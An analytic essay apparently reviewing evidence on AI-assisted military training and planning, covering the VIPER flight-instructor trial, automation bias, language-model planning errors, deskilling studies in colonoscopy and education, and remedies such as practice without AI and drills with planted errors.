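The Naval Air Warfare Center Training Systems Division (NAWCTSD) came closer to isolating the effect of automated teaching when it tested an early version of VIPER, a virtual instructor that guides student pilots and comments on their manoeuvres in a virtual-reality trainer. Of 292 students who agreed to practise for at least 18 hours in their free time, 116 finished. Of those, 52 used VIPER and 64 did assigned exercises without a virtual instructor. The researchers compared their grades with the records of 4,179 other students, who had used the trainers as they liked or had no access to them.

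| Comparison | Share of training events with significantly better grades |
|---|---|
| Free use of the trainer, against no access | 76% |
| Assigned exercises, against free use | 42% |
| Assigned exercises with VIPER, against the same without it | 3% (one event) |

Practice seems to have helped much more than the virtual instructor did. Students who gave up 18 hours of free time may have been unusually keen, which could explain part of the advantage over free use. That matters less for the last comparison, where both groups had to practise, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The grades came from the normal flying course, so the study tested whether practice carried over to other training. Its summary omits how many of the graded events took place in an aircraft.

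In *Evaluating the impact of virtual reality-integrated flight training*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that civilian flight school students who trained partly in virtual reality needed fewer flight hours than other students and passed their practical tests at similar rates. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the training methods, and the result concerns virtual reality more than AI.

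### Deciding who is qualified

Instructors told NAWCTSD that VIPER graded some manoeuvres too rigidly. For example, it did not allow for the several correct ways to fly a landing pattern. If such grades decided who qualified, competent pilots could fail, and others would learn to fly only in the way the software grades as correct.

Scores that trainees earn with AI help are another poor basis for qualification. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the whole difference, but an assisted score misleads an examiner whatever the cause. An officer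 who may have to plan without a network therefore has to take at least part of her test without one.

### Officers who plan with language models

Military schools and units are now training people to use AI, and most published results concern speed or attitudes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public on automation bias. Defense One (2026) reported that it covered 236 cadets and 702 members of the public, and took it as good news that cadets "can be trained" to be suitably sceptical of AI. The comparison can't establish that, because West Point selects its cadets as well as training them. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to test cadets before and after a course, or compare them with cadets who had not yet taken it.

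At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, some students could use a language model in four planning exercises during 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students used it more when they worked outside their own speciality. One artillery officer was much keener on it when planning supply or information operations. So students relied on the model most where they were least able to spot its mistakes.

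Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute that AI tools had helped the brigade's staff produce three full operations orders in about 23 hours each at a training centre in Louisiana. The drafts contained wrong unit names, boundaries in the wrong order, made-up control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, which the officers credit to training and discipline. The account doesn't show how many errors they missed. The chiefs had presumably learned to plan before these tools existed, an advantage the next generation may not have.

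### Whether skill declines

In her study for UNIDIR, Grand-Clément reports experts' fear that few people would still be able to plan if software did most of the planning. She adds that forces might struggle whenever they lost electricity or computing power. The published studies she cites are about airline pilots. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), one from 2014 found that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but became worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The other, from 2016, concluded that automation also erodes fine motor skills. The loss of diagnostic skill matters more here, because someone checking a forecast needs that skill more than fine motor control.

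Direct military evidence is scarce. No published study appears to have tested military staff on a task, let them use AI for it for several months and then tested them again without it. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a US Army staff college experiment that measured how long a planning step took and how good the results were. The paper argues that well-designed use of AI would sharpen skills, but the experiment did not test this. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports a former senior official's worries alongside civilian research. A Just Security article warns of weaker skills across the national security workforce, and its evidence includes a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera.

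That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), is the best-known evidence from working professionals. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes its design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a different result from Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

| | Poland, 2025 | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
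| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Meaning of "after" | Doctors were using AI in other examinations | Doctors had stopped using AI |
| Measure | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous | Share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm |
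| Result | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

The Polish researchers compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so a change in patients or in the season could explain some of the fall. After they adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower, at 0.69 times their earlier level (plausible range 0.53 to 0.89). In Norway neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without AI again.

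The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds were 0.93 times the earlier figure. The plausible range, 0.76 to 1.12, includes both no change and a moderate loss, and it overlaps with the Polish range. The less experienced doctors had gained up to two more years of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss, and some performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Both studies are about spotting something in an image, which is closer to inspecting a gearbox than to drafting a plan.

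Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial in which high-school pupils with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice than pupils without it, but worse once it was removed. A tutor designed to guide pupils largely avoided this harm. The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) had a similar result, and people whose AI help was removed also gave up on more problems. In the first experiment, more people may have dropped out of the comparison group, which could have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers addressed this in a second one. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI became weaker at reading and debugging code, skills they would need to check an AI's work.

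Other evidence suggests that AI can improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain lasted at least a week. A plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that AI helps people learn when it explains things and harms learning when it does the exercise for them. On present evidence, loss of skill is a credible risk for military staff, but its size is unknown and probably depends on how they use the software.

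### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

A person who cannot do a task often cannot judge an AI system's answer. To notice that a travel time is 45 minutes too short, an officer needs some idea of how fast a column of lorries moves on a bad road. But a supply planner can see that a hospital is getting nothing without being able to calculate the best allocation, and a mechanic can open a gearbox and check it without understanding the model that flagged it.

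Armed forces therefore don't have to preserve every skill that software replaces. For each use, they need to work out what people must know to check the software's output, and make sure they keep that knowledge. This applies even if human control should cover only the use of force, because an officer who has never estimated civilian harm herself will find it hard to question a program's estimate before an attack. Loss of skill is also easy to miss under rules that classify programs by possible harm, because it builds up over years across many programs that each look harmless.

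### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to practise without the system. The brigade's officers recommend this because they expect connections to fail in war. But it takes a lot of time. In the staff college experiment, 14 students needed about five hours (70 working hours in total) for a planning step that two students with AI finished in two hours (four in total). The experimenters rated the AI version only 60 percent equivalent to the human one, mainly because it lacked maps and diagrams. A unit could save time by doing only the most important parts by hand, such as estimating travel times.

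An instructor who must sign off on trainees can catch one who has learned the simulator instead of the task. But instructors are expensive and don't always grade alike, so Emerson and colleagues had to hold sessions to align the instructors' standards. An instructor should record her own grade before she sees the software's. The US Army expects its newer AI-enabled training systems to support small-unit exercises without trainers, which would save money but remove the person best placed to notice that the software is wrong.

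*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a third remedy, drills with planted errors. In its hypothetical military example, operators review flawed threat analyses, and commanders might respond to the results by introducing a checklist. Such drills can be stressful, and a planted error that slipped into a real operation could kill someone, so the drills should be run in exercises. They also need a fairly large number of planted errors, because a planner who catches only 70 percent of errors still has about a 15 percent chance of finding at least nine out of ten.

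Periodic tests without AI are cheaper than full exercises and can reveal a decline in skill before an emergency does. But people may study only for the test, and a commander who is short of staff will be reluctant to suspend someone who fails. These tests also measure a different skill from planted errors, since an officer may be good at finding mistakes in a draft but unable to write a plan when the server is down.

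There is little evidence from armed forces for any of these four remedies. A staff college could gather some by randomly assigning officers to three groups for a year. One group would always plan with AI, another would plan without it in every fourth exercise, and the third would never use it. All three would take the same tests at the start and end of the year and again six months later, each time once without AI and once with AI drafts that contained planted errors. The graders would not know which group each officer was in.

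Such a study would need about 65 officers in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 215 to detect one as small as Contractor and Reyes found. If the officers who always used AI did as well as the others on both tests, there would be much less reason to worry about lost skill. If they planned worse without AI but caught just as many errors, the loss would matter mainly when systems fail, and armed forces could concentrate on preparing for such failures.

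### What trainees and instructors need to be able to do

A trainee should know how the software has assessed her skill and which exercises it used. She needs to be able to repeat an exercise in a different form, and to ask for a human examiner if she thinks a grade is wrong. She should also have the right to say that she isn't ready, even if the program has passed her, because she may know that she has been guessing when the software has no record of it.

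Instructors need to see the exercises behind a score, change their order and overrule the result in either direction. Failing someone the software has passed will be harder than passing someone it has failed, especially in a service short of pilots. The Air Force's early experiment showed that individual pacing makes progress hard to predict, and its instructors planned to add fixed milestones, according to the 12th Flying Training Wing's *Pilot Training Next cadre discuss lessons learned, way forward*. Those milestones would be good times to test trainees without the software. Instructors can run such a test only if they have kept the skill themselves, so they need regular practice too.
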